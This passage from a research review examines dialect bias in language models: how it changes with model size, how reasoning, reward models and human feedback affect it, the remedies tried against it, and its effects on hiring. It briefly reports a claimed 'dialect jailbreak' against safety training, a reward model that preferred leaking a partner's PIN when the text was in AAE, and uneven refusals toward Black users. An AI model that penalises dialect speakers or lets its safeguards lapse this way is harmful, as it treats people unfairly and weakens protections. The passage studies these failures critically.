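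Sharper predictions can still do harm, because software that picks words according to their probabilities will produce the stereotypical ones more often. But this would mean that larger models express all their associations more strongly, not that they have learned more prejudice. Researchers could test this by measuring harmless associations in the same models and checking whether they grow at the same rate as the stereotypical ones.

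### German dialects in larger and smaller models

Bui and colleagues tested newer models on seven varieties: Low German, North Frisian, Saterfrisian, Ripuarian, Rhine Franconian, Alemannic and Bavarian. (Linguists usually class the two Frisian varieties as separate languages.) They took 50 articles from each variety's Wikipedia. GPT-4o translated the articles into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation. More than 40 percent of Germans speak a regional dialect, and most of them are white, so the study also tests whether models penalise dialects that have no link to a racial minority.

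The researchers chose six traits that earlier studies had linked to dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated. In the association task, a model divides adjectives between a dialect writer and a standard-language writer. If four of each writer's five adjectives fit the stereotype, the bias score is 0.6 (4/5 + 4/5 − 1). In the decision task, the model makes a decision about each writer, such as which job to recommend. A stereotypical decision counted as 1 and the opposite as −1, so an average of 0.5 means that 75 of 100 decisions were stereotypical.

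All ten models were biased. GPT-5 Mini, the only closed model, scored the maximum of 1.0 for *uneducated* in the association task with dialect text. The results for friendliness are harder to interpret. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, and the models' decisions reflected this, but in the association task the models more often linked dialect with *unfriendly* adjectives. This pattern resembles the broad negative shift in the adjectives for AAE writers.

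Eight of the models form four pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Bui and colleagues compared the two sizes on each of the six traits, which gives 24 comparisons per test. They ran every test once with dialect text and once with only a label such as *Writes in Alemannic German dialect*.

| Test | Significant differences (of 24) | Larger model more biased |
|---|---|---|
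| Association, dialect text | 20 | 18 |
| Association, dialect named | 19 | 14 |
| Decision, dialect text | 22 | 22 |
| Decision, dialect named | 18 | 17 |

The differences were often large. The next table gives the effect size (Cohen's d) for decisions about dialect text, averaged over the six traits.

| Family | Smaller model | Effect size | Larger model | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.41 | 70 billion | 0.75 |
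| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.26 | 72 billion | 0.67 |
| Aya Expanse | 8 billion | 0.15 | 32 billion | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.46 | 27 billion | 0.61 |

Gemma's two versions are the closest in size and also have the smallest difference in bias.

Comparing two models from one family is a stronger design than sorting unrelated models into size classes. Such models usually share an architecture, most of their training data and a similar procedure for later training, so fewer things besides size can explain a difference between them. In this study, both models in each pair had also been further trained on instructions, which avoids the problem with GPT3.5. The design is still imperfect because developers sometimes train a small model partly on the outputs of a larger one.

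The two other models show why comparisons across model families can mislead. Leo-HessianAI 70B, built from the older Llama 2 with extra German text, had an average effect size of 0.25, lower than that of the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 Mini had the highest average, 1.17, but OpenAI has not published the model's size.

The 22 of 22 result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons come from only four pairs of models, all judging the same texts. A model that judges dialect writers to be uneducated will probably judge them to be careless too. If size made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 16 chance that the larger model showed more bias overall in all four pairs.

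Two sizes per family are also too few to show whether bias rises steadily, levels off, or rises and then falls. Among GPT2's four versions, for example, bias is 0.087 in base, 0.105 in large and 0.089 in xl, so comparing only two of them could show growth, decline or almost no change. The German results are good evidence that models of 27 to 72 billion parameters are more biased than smaller models in the same families, but not that a model ten times larger would be more biased still.

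### Noisy text and noisy answers

To test whether the larger models were reacting to unusual spelling rather than to dialect, Bui and colleagues damaged the standard German texts. They used much the same method as Hofmann and colleagues had used on tweets, but gave each word a 50 percent chance of being changed instead of 25 percent. Every model was more biased against dialect than against damaged text, except on friendliness. The difference was significant in all models for *careless* and *rural* and in most models for the other traits. The models also found the dialect text easier to predict than the damaged text, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the bias.

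However, this control only tests whether the bias exists. Bui and colleagues do not report whether the reaction to damaged text also increased with model size. If it did, part of the growth in bias would be a harsher response to any departure from standard German. The trait *rural* is also hard to interpret, because dialect speakers are more likely to live in the country. A larger model that assigns the dialect writer a house among open fields may simply have learned more about Germany, but this explanation does not work for the trait *careless*.

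A more serious alternative is that small models give more random answers. Suppose two models have the same stereotype, but the smaller one picks a writer at random for 40 percent of the adjectives. Half of those random picks will match the stereotype by luck, so the smaller model will make the stereotypical choice 80 percent of the time and score 0.6, while the larger one scores 1.0. The larger model would look more biased when it is only more consistent. Excluding unreadable answers, as Bui and colleagues did in the association task, doesn't solve this, because a random answer can be in perfect format.

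In the tweet ratings collected by Kondapally and colleagues, the apparent effect of model size depends on how bias is measured. When LLaMA-3.1-8B rated tweets one at a time, Cohen's d suggested that it was mostly weakly biased. Yet it had the largest counterfactual fairness gaps of the three models, a measure that counts differences in either direction. Its gap for incoherence was 0.27, for example, while most of the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini were between 0.08 and 0.17. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than LLaMA-3.1-8B, so one could use Cohen's d to argue that the bias grows with size, or the fairness gap to argue that it shrinks. Kondapally and colleagues interpret LLaMA's large gaps as sensitivity to dialect, but random variation in its ratings could also contribute, because it raises the fairness gap and lowers Cohen's d.

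Consistency itself matters when a model chooses between people, because a model that always makes the stereotypical choice will reject more dialect speakers than one that makes it 80 percent of the time. But if bias grows with size because bigger models are more consistent, then they will apply every preference more reliably, including any good ones that developers train into them.

### Newer models and reasoning

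A newer model is not necessarily larger, and companies rarely publish the sizes of their closed models. Comparing generations measures the combined effect of new data, new training methods and perhaps a different size. Törnberg found that all 19 models he tested, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, rated AAE text as less professional. The bias persisted in newer models, but his study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of size.

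There is more evidence about other kinds of implicit bias, in which a model reacts to a name or another indirect cue to someone's group. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) measured how differently four generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, treated members of different groups. GPT-3 showed significant explicit bias in all 12 cases, with an average difference of 0.808. GPT-4-turbo showed it in none, and GPT-4o in one. Implicit bias increased over the same generations.

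*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same split between explicit and implicit bias as parameters and training data increase. At 405 billion parameters, the explicit stereotype score was 0.03, while the implicit score was about 0.72. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes work by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues in which models like GPT-4 and the larger Llama 2 chat models tended to have more implicit bias than the smallest models. Bui and colleagues adapted their German tests from Bai's, so the two sets of results may share the same weakness, which is that consistent answers get higher bias scores.

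Other results suggest the opposite. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested models on questions that implied a person's group only through characteristics associated with it. When the text contained the correct answer, three closed models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude-4.5-Haiku, were highly accurate and had almost no implicit bias. When it didn't, they often guessed instead of saying that they couldn't know, but their associations were still less stereotypical than those of the open-weight models. Among the open-weight models, which ranged from 4 to 120 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B had the highest implicit bias score, 0.39, compared with 0.23 for Mistral-7B and 0.28 for the still smaller Phi-4-mini. These models come from different families, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, but the closed models show that a capable model can have very little implicit bias on some tests.

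GPT-5 Mini did well on those questions but had the strongest bias of any model in the decisions about German dialect writers. The two tests differ in many ways, and a question with a correct answer leaves less room for prejudice than a forced choice between strangers. A developer who relied on the first test would miss the bias found in the second.

The most encouraging evidence comes from reasoning models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) uses a word association test on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with and without reasoning before the answer. The test uses the same scale as the German association task.

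| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing, because the researchers used the same model and only switched its reasoning on or off. The two OpenAI models may differ in other ways, and the researchers only told Llama to think step by step. Reasoning cut Claude's bias by more than two thirds without changing its parameter count, so developers can outweigh any effect of size on that test.

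It is less clear that reasoning would reduce bias against dialect. It most reduced the stereotype linking race with guilt and barely reduced the one about skin tone, perhaps because words like *dark* and *light* have many meanings unrelated to people. Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as *restore* and *cause*, and reasoning did not reduce those associations. Plausibly, reasoning gives some models a chance to detect a well-known prejudice and avoid it. Far fewer people recognise contempt for a dialect as a prejudice, so a model is less likely to have learned to avoid it.

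The results for AAE itself are mixed. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested prompts that told models to reason about their judgements, including whether these were based on what a person said or how they said it. The prompts reduced the bias in Claude Haiku and Phi-4 Mini but increased it in Llama 3.2. With reasoning, Llama 3.2 gave AAE writers the job of janitor seven times, up from three. It also called the SAE writer trustworthy in 14 of 15 answers and the AAE writer in only two. The samples are small, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

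Reasoning could even worsen the bias in the long run. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that the mathematics and programming problems used to train reasoning models may push them towards standard English. But their evidence is about how models write, and a model that writes in SAE isn't necessarily biased against people who don't.

### Why larger models might be more biased

Bias may grow with model size because larger models are better at recognising dialects. A model that can't tell AAE from typing errors can't apply a stereotype about AAE speakers to the writer. If so, bias should depend on recognition rather than size, and should stop growing when recognition stops improving. *DialectLLM* reports that recognition improves with size up to a point and then levels off. Some very large models remain poor at it. Qwen3-235B correctly identified Canadian English only 15 percent of the time,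 compared with 31 percent for the smaller GPT-OSS-120B. If recognition drives the bias, such models should be less biased against the varieties they fail to recognise than their size would suggest.

The German results are a better test of whether larger models are more biased because they recognise dialect better. If so, the difference between large and small models should disappear when the prompt names the dialect, since the model doesn't have to recognise it. In the association task, the larger model was more biased in 14 of 19 significant comparisons when the dialect was named, compared with 18 of 20 when it wasn't. In the decision task, the larger model was still more biased in 17 of 18 comparisons when the dialect was named. Recognition may contribute to the growth in bias, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. GPT2 also fits this explanation poorly, since its larger versions got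 much better at predicting AAE without becoming more prejudiced.

Another explanation is that the prejudice is in the training text and larger models learn more of it. Hofmann and colleagues mention "Mock Ebonics", the parodies of AAE that people post online. A small model may learn only that such text is informal, while a larger one may also learn the attitude behind it. This fits the German results with named dialects, because larger models would know more stereotypes about Bavarians as well as more of their dialect. If this explanation is right, overt racism should also grow with size unless developers prevent it. GPT3's high overt score fits that prediction, but T5's overt score fell steadily as its covert score rose.

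The third explanation is that developers' safety work targets insults to named groups and mostly ignores dialect. This explains why overt and covert bias would move apart after human feedback training and why nothing stops covert bias from growing, but not why it grows. It also doesn't account for T5, since the two kinds of bias moved apart in its larger versions without any human feedback training. Data filtering could explain the T5 result, because the word filter used on C4, T5's training data, probably removed much open racism and left the subtler kind. A larger T5 would then learn more thoroughly from text that contained little open racism but still disparaged Black people's grammar. GPT2 shows no sign of this effect, as its overt scores go up and down with no clear trend.

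All of these explanations may be partly right, but experiments could separate them. To test the role of recognition, researchers could further train a small model only to label dialects, using texts that contain no opinions about the speakers. If its bias rose towards that of a larger model in the same family, recognition would be an important cause. To test the role of the training text, they could train models of several sizes from scratch, once on ordinary web text and once on the same text without the passages that mock or disparage AAE. If larger models learn more of the prejudice in those passages, bias should grow with size in the first set and much less in the second.

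Testing the role of safety work would require a model family with at least four sizes, and access to each model before and after human feedback training. If covert bias already grew with size before that training, the training could not have caused that growth. The same models should also do a harmless version of the task, such as matching adjectives to two writers who describe a quiet hobby and a noisy one. If larger models gave the expected answer more consistently there too, some of the apparent growth in prejudice would be growth in consistency. This second test needs no new training and would take an afternoon with the models that Bui and colleagues used, so it makes sense to start there.

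## Human feedback and other attempts to remove the bias

Human feedback training makes a model less likely to insult a racial group, but it may do little to reduce bias against people who write in AAE. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT3 with its successor, GPT3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. GPT3.5 described Black people far more favourably than GPT3 did, although its associations with AAE had hardly changed. Researchers have since tried remedies aimed at dialect itself, with partial success at best.

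### GPT3 and GPT3.5

The table shows the averages for both models. Favourability runs from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT3 | GPT3.5 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 | yes |
| Covert favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 | no |
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | yes |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | no |

GPT3's top five adjectives for Black people were *aggressive*, *loud*, *radical*, *musical* and *lazy*. In GPT3.5, only *musical* remained, alongside compliments such as *brilliant*. For AAE writers, GPT3's list was *dirty*, *ignorant*, *stupid*, *loud* and *lazy*, and GPT3.5's list was just as negative.

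The gap between overt and covert favourability therefore grew from 0.93 to 2.08, entirely because the overt associations improved. This is a problem even if the covert bias stayed the same, because a developer who tests a model only by naming groups would conclude that feedback had removed the racism.

Hofmann and colleagues go further in their discussion and claim that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but their own tests don't support this. The rise in covert strength could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3), and covert favourability moved slightly in the opposite direction. The tests don't rule out an effect either. They seem to compare only nine values per model, one for each prompt template. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.10 for the change in covert strength, so feedback could have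 weakened the stereotype a little or strengthened it by more than half.

The comparison also involves only one pair of models. Hofmann and colleagues say it isolates the effect of human feedback, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

### How preferences become a training signal

People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers usually train a reward model to predict their preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. In the standard method, the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer answer A to answer B:

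P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts about a 73 percent chance that people will choose A. When people chose A, training raises A's score relative to B's. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers, in which case the language model's own probabilities imply a score for each answer.

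Any preference for SAE in a reward model's scores would become part of the training signal. Suppose the reward model scores the SAE version of an answer one point higher than an AAE version with the same meaning. In effect, it predicts that people would choose the SAE version 73 percent of the time, and a language model trained on these scores will learn to write SAE.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for such preferences, including some of the kind that developers train directly on pairs of answers. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted all the text into AAE with software that applies ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules. They counted a reward model as correct when it gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 were less accurate in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically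 significant for 12.

Some of the errors concerned safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN. In the AAE version, it scored the PIN higher. Another model scored answers to a request to interpret blood test results, which was worded identically in both conditions. It scored a cautious answer higher when the answers were in SAE, but an enthusiastic offer to help higher when they were in AAE.

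These errors show a comprehension gap, because the reward models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models preferred one dialect by having them score the same content in both. On the converted text, all 17 models favoured SAE, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. On 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them the tweets from matched guise probing, six models favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant difference.

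The reward models may therefore have been penalising awkward text. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the naturalness of text from the spelling software at only 3.01 out of 5. Mire and colleagues suggest that the results may also be mixed because the tweets had no prompt and are unlike the answers that reward models normally score. Both explanations are plausible, and researchers could separate them by asking AAE speakers to write pairs of answers to real prompts. So far, there is good evidence that reward models disfavour software-made AAE, but only mixed evidence that they disfavour AAE as people write it. Yang varied the dialect of the question instead of the answer and found that preferences changed direction from task to task.

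When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models still preferred an SAE answer to an AAE one. This may help explain why chatbots rarely reply in AAE, although the test used the same converted text.

Penalizing answers written in AAE would teach a model to avoid writing it, which is different from teaching it to associate people who write AAE with laziness. Changing that association would require training on prompts that quote someone's AAE and answers that describe the person. Such prompts are probably rare, while developers have an obvious reason to include questions that name racial groups. That would explain why feedback greatly changed GPT3.5's overt associations but had little effect on its covert ones.

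### Users who state their race

If training makes a model cautious when a group is named, the model may treat users who state their race differently from users who only write in a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* tested this with two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Each model completed 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion or politics, under six conditions. In three, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In two others, the instruction was in AAE or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control was an SAE instruction with no personal details.

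Qwen never refused. Gemma gave the following numbers of evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt instead of completing the sentence.

| What the user wrote | Evasive replies (of 2,219) |
|---|---|
| SAE, stating that he is Black | 630 |
| AAE, no identity stated | 116 |
| SAE, no identity stated | 95 |
| Singlish, no identity stated | 16 |

*Dialect vs Demographics* calls this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets users past a model's safety training. Singlish prompts did produce fewer evasions than the control, a plain SAE instruction. The results don't support that description for AAE, because AAE prompts produced more evasions than the control. They produced fewer only when compared with prompts that stated an identity.

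Even that comparison is weaker evidence about race than it seems. The white and Singaporean profiles together produced 848 evasive replies, so adding personal details of any kind made Gemma much more evasive. The clearest evidence about race comes from comparing users who said they were Black with users who said they were white. The study estimated that the Black profile raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points.

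Safety training also probably didn't cause most of these failures, since only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit policy refusals. Asking for the full prompt is a natural response to half a sentence, but confusion alone wouldn't explain why it happened more often to Black users.

The models' completions were slightly more negative in tone after dialect instructions than after a stated identity. In one example, users who said they were Black or Singaporean got vague references to a politician's "legal trouble", while those who wrote in AAE or Singlish got the harsher but more useful answer that he had been to prison.

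The only AAE in this experiment was the instruction, a single artificial sentence containing the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response". The results suggest that Gemma reacted to a stated race in a way that it did not react to this imitation of AAE. They cover only how models serve users, and a model that readily answers an AAE speaker's question may still rate that person as less intelligent.

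### Telling a model to ignore dialect

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Kondapally and colleagues told LLaMA-3.1-8B that the same meaning can be expressed in different dialects and that dialect should not influence its evaluation. The model then rated the paired tweets on the same 12 traits as before.

The instruction had small and inconsistent effects. It reduced the gap between the dialects on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. The study contradicts itself on side-by-side ratings. Its main text reports that the instruction reduced bias, but a figure caption reports that the improvements were not consistent. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave very unstable ratings even without the instruction, so some of the changes may be noise. Kondapally and colleagues consider the method unreliable because its effect depends on the wording and varies between runs.

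The traits included intelligence and laziness, but the prompt asked the model to rate the tweet's content rather than its writer. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* asked about the writers, and also found mixed results from prompts that told models to check their own reasoning.

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, prompting with instructions and worked examples was also less effective than directly changing models' internal states at getting them to continue AAE text in AAE.

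Telling a model to ignore dialect can work only if the model can recognize dialect. A model that treats *he up stairs* as a mistake, rather than as regular AAE grammar, may follow the instruction and still mark the writer down for it.

### Training for equal scores

Counterfactual fairness fine-tuning changes the model itself. A judgment is counterfactually fair if changing only the dialect would not change the judgment. Kondapally and colleagues recorded the scores that LLaMA-3.1-8B gave to the SAE version of each tweet, then trained the model to give those scores to both versions. If it had rated the SAE tweet 4 for politeness and the AAE tweet 2, the target for both became 4. They used the SAE scores because these were less negative, not because they consider SAE the norm.

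The training took only about an hour. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The researchers kept a tenth of the data for the final test.

When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the dialects shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. The study contradicts itself on which traits improved. For example, its introduction lists intelligence among the successes, but its results section reports a wider gap. In the side-by-side test, the results section reports smaller gaps on four traits and larger gaps on eight.

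The training examples may explain why the benefit didn't carry over. The targets came from ratings of single tweets, so the model could learn what to write in that format without losing its underlying preference for SAE. That preference could still affect the scores when the model compares tweets. An obvious next step would be to add pairs of tweets, in both orders, to the training.

The results are harder to interpret because the training also made the model refuse far fewer prompts. Before it, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused about 40 percent of the single-tweet prompts. Afterwards, it refused about 5 percent of the AAE ones and 3 percent of the SAE ones. The "after" scores therefore include many tweets missing from the "before" scores, and these may well be the ruder ones. Measuring the change only on tweets the model rated both times would solve this.

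Equal scores across dialects also don't prove that the training worked. A model that gave every tweet a 3 on every trait would be useless as a rater even though it had no dialect gap. The targets discourage this because they differ from tweet to tweet, but a fair test should also check that the trained model can still tell a polite tweet from a rude one.

Like the prompt instruction, this fine-tuning was tested on ratings of content that resemble judgments of people. No one has shown that it changes the jobs or verdicts a model would assign to an AAE writer.

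### Steering the internal state

As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its internal state, which later layers use to predict the next word. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs, without changing its parameters. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, researchers ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts through each model and subtracted the SAE state from the AAE state in each pair. The average difference gives the direction the model's state moves when a text is in AAE rather than SAE.

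To find out where to apply the change, the researchers added random noise to the AAE features in a text and then restored the original state at one layer at a time. They chose the four layers whose restoration did most to make the model prefer an AAE continuation. At each of those layers, steering applies the formula

new state = old state + β × w × v

Here *v* is the dialect direction scaled to length 1, *w* is larger for layers that matter more, and β sets the overall strength.

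In the main test, each model received the start of an AAE tweet and chose between an AAE and an SAE continuation. The table shows how often each model chose AAE, with LoRA fine-tuning for comparison.

| Model | Unchanged (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral | 29.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
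| Gemma-3 | 42.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering worked better than fine-tuning in every model, with few side effects. When the opening was in SAE, the models chose the SAE continuation almost as often as they did before steering. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Perplexity on SAE rose by less than 5 percent in five of the models, but by 19 percent in Phi-3.

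Three AAE speakers on the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered text a better match for the dialect in 73 percent of cases and the unsteered text in 10 percent. They also judged the steered text to be exaggerated much less often than the unsteered text, which matters because crude steering towards AAE could easily have produced caricature.

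In the study's initial audit, Gemma-3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4 percent of the time without steering, slightly more often than the steered model did here. The two tests used different tweets from the same collection, but that is unlikely to explain why the unsteered model scored 20 points lower in this test. The size of the improvement may therefore depend on details of the test.

Steering addresses a problem for people who want a model to continue or edit their writing in their own voice. But the study tested it only on language, not on judgments of people. The closest evidence on such judgments is the study's sentiment labels. With steering, Phi-4 gave 86 percent of tweets the same label in both dialects, up from 74 percent, and the other models improved too.

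There is a specific reason to doubt that steering would reduce prejudice. It adds the same vector to every text, whatever the dialect. Suppose this raises the log probability of *lazy* by an amount *s* after both the AAE text and the SAE text. The association score is then

(log P(*lazy* after AAE) + s) − (log P(*lazy* after SAE) + s)

and *s* cancels, so the bias is unchanged. Real models are not that simple, and the sentiment results show that steering can bring a model's responses to the two dialects closer together. It could also make a model treat everyone more like an AAE writer, with the stereotypes included. Running matched guise probing on the steered models would settle the question.

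### Should a model be blind to dialect?

A more drastic approach is to prevent the model from distinguishing the dialects, so that it can't penalise one of them. Some systems translate AAE text into SAE before it reaches the model, and developers could also try to delete the direction that represents dialect in the model's internal state.

The objection to making a model blind to dialect is that it would serve AAE speakers worse. A model needs to recognise AAE to know that *he be singin'* describes a habit. Translation can lose the meaning before the text reaches the model, as when the paid translators misread *finna* as "finally". Blindness to dialect could therefore reduce the gap in how the model judges AAE speakers and others, but widen the gap in how well it understands them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adds that translation erases the user's dialect, and cites research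 in which Black users found it hurtful when a model corrected their writing.

Recognising a dialect doesn't require judging its speaker. Linguists identify African American English (AAE) better than almost anyone and don't conclude that its speakers are lazy. A fair model would likewise use dialect to work out what someone means, then give the same judgment for the same meaning. Counterfactual fairness fine-tuning aims for this by constraining only the final scores, so the model can still use dialect to interpret the text.

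It is unclear whether current models can understand a dialect without letting it affect how they judge its speakers. Yang trained simple classifiers to identify the dialect of a question from a model's internal state just before it answered, and they were at least 99 percent accurate for all nine models tested. Information about dialect is therefore still available when a model makes a judgment, although this doesn't prove that the model uses it. More encouragingly, the larger versions of GPT2 predicted AAE better but weren't clearly more prejudiced, so models don't necessarily judge speakers more harshly as they get better at understanding their dialect.

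The objection is a good reason to reject remedies that erase dialect, but it doesn't justify tolerating prejudice to preserve comprehension. It also implies that researchers should measure both gaps whenever they test a remedy. Kondapally and colleagues measured trait ratings but not whether the fine-tuned model still understood AAE. The steering study measured language and general ability but not what the models inferred about writers. Anyone with access to the altered models could run the ReDial problems and matched guise probing on each one, before and after the change. A good remedy would bring stereotype strength close to zero without reducing the number of AAE problems the model solves.

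## Dialect, names and accents in hiring

Recent language models seldom rate applicants lower for having a Black name, and several slightly favour applicants with such names. But models of the same generation rate people as less hireable when they write in AAE. An employer who tests hiring software only by swapping the names on résumés could therefore find no bias against Black applicants and still turn away those who write in AAE. How often that happens depends partly on where in the hiring process the software processes dialect.

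### Where dialect shows up

A polished résumé may contain no dialect. A line like *Managed a team of five* has no subject and no form of "to be", so a reader can't tell whether its writer would say *he is working* or *he workin'*. Many applicants also write their résumés and cover letters with chatbots, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Chatbots rarely use AAE unless asked.

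Dialect is more likely to show in answers to open questions, messages to a recruiter, social media posts and interviews. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies transcribe recorded interview answers and score them for clarity, keywords or sentiment. Someone who writes SAE in a cover letter may well speak AAE in the interview. A name is the easiest cue to test because it is on nearly every application from the start.

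### Matching jobs to tweets

Hofmann and colleagues ran matched guise probing with 84 occupations in place of the adjectives. The models linked AAE most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and with entertainment jobs such as singer and comedian. They linked SAE most strongly with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, which require a university degree.

For 65 of the occupations, the researchers also tested whether the association score predicted the job's prestige. The regression line has a slope of −7.8 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.053, so a job one standard deviation closer to AAE is on average about 0.4 points less prestigious (7.8 × 0.053). The scores account for about a fifth of the variation in prestige (R² = 0.193), a moderate relationship equivalent to a correlation of −0.44.

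The slope is negative for every model but weaker for GPT3.5, which linked AAE especially strongly with music and entertainment. The weaker slope doesn't mean GPT3.5 is less biased, because assuming that a Black person must be a singer is an old stereotype that a prestige scale can't measure.

The average association score across all the jobs was −0.046, so a typical job was between 4 and 5 percent less probable after AAE text. The models could have moved that probability to unlisted jobs or to words that aren't jobs, so the score isn't enough to support Hofmann and colleagues' conclusion that the models are less likely to link AAE speakers with any job. The prestige result avoids this problem because it compares the listed jobs with each other.

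The experiment measured guesses about a writer's occupation, not hiring decisions. A guess that an AAE writer is more likely to be a cook than an economist would be a terrible basis for choosing between two applicants for an economist job, even if past discrimination has made that guess statistically accurate.

### The same models, tested with names and dialect

Törnberg asked 19 models directly whether people were hireable. To test names, he wrote 211 short introductions with content such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home" and changed only the first name. To test dialect, he wrote each of 15 introductions in both SAE and AAE. His other 20 pairs of texts were angry or frustrated messages, which he used only to test for toxicity and anger. The table shows the difference in the share of *yes* answers, averaged over the models, and how many of the 19 models differed in that direction.

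| Question | AAE minus SAE (points) | Models | Black names minus white names (points) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 | +3.1 | 19 |
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 | −0.9 | 15 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 | −2.0 | 15 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | 16 | −6.0 | 18 |
| Poor | +7.8 | 16 | +0.5 | 12 |

The penalty for AAE on hireability was statistically significant in 14 models. The advantage for Black names appeared in all 19 models but was not significant in any single one. This agreement would be very unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but they judged the same texts and probably learned from much of the same data. The advantage is best described as small and widespread. Arab and Asian names also had an advantage, of 7.6 and 3.0 points respectively, but Hispanic names did not.

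Although the models favored Black names in hiring, most rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, and the difference was significant in seven of them. Whatever causes the hiring preference has not removed the stereotypes behind other judgments.

The difference in sign between −30.5 and +3.1 is more informative than the difference in size. A first name is one word, while Törnberg's AAE versions used nine dialect features wherever the grammar allowed, so the cue appeared repeatedly. A model equally sensitive to race in both experiments could therefore have responded more strongly to the dialect, but it should have responded in the same direction.

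Two features of the experiment probably enlarged the penalty for AAE. Each prompt contained ten texts drawn at random from both dialects, so AAE and SAE nearly always appeared together. Kondapally and colleagues found that this kind of comparison greatly widened the gap in DeepSeek-V3, though not consistently in every model. The introductions also contained no qualifications, so the models had little besides style to judge. A work history might outweigh the dialect, particularly for a strong candidate. The exact figure of 30.5 points deserves little weight because it comes from only 15 pairs, all by the same researcher.

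### Does "professional" describe the person or the prose?

The largest gap is in professional tone, and it is also the easiest to defend, because the question is about how a text sounds and the AAE versions contain *ain't*, *gon'* and words like *workin'*. Many people who don't speak AAE would also avoid these words in a job application. Törnberg did not test casual SAE, so we can't tell from his results how much of the gap is a reaction to informality.

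Some of his figures support this objection. The gap for "educated speaker" was 68.8 points, but the gap for having attended university was only 6.1. If the models had really concluded that the AAE writers lacked an education, the second gap should have been much larger. They seem to have reacted mainly to the language. (Another possibility is that they rarely answered *yes* about university in either dialect, since the introductions didn't mention education.)

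Informality can't explain everything, though. These are the shares of *yes* answers from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the model with the most significant differences.

| Question | SAE (%) | AAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Educated speaker | 96.1 | 0.4 |
| Hireable | 80.8 | 54.3 |
| Prison | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Drug user | 0.4 | 26.9 |

A casual tone is no reason to associate someone with prison or drugs. The model also rated just over half of the AAE writers as hireable but none of their texts as professional, so its hireability ratings did not simply reflect its ratings of professionalism.

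Even an accurate description of tone can keep someone from getting a job. If an employer's software scores written answers for professionalism, most AAE writers will end up near the bottom, regardless of how the model would rate their character. Formal writing is a reasonable requirement for a press officer, who has to write SAE all day, but usually not for a warehouse worker. An employer can't tell from one informal text whether its writer can also write SAE, as many AAE speakers can. An employer who needs that skill can ask every applicant for a formal letter.

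### What résumé audits find

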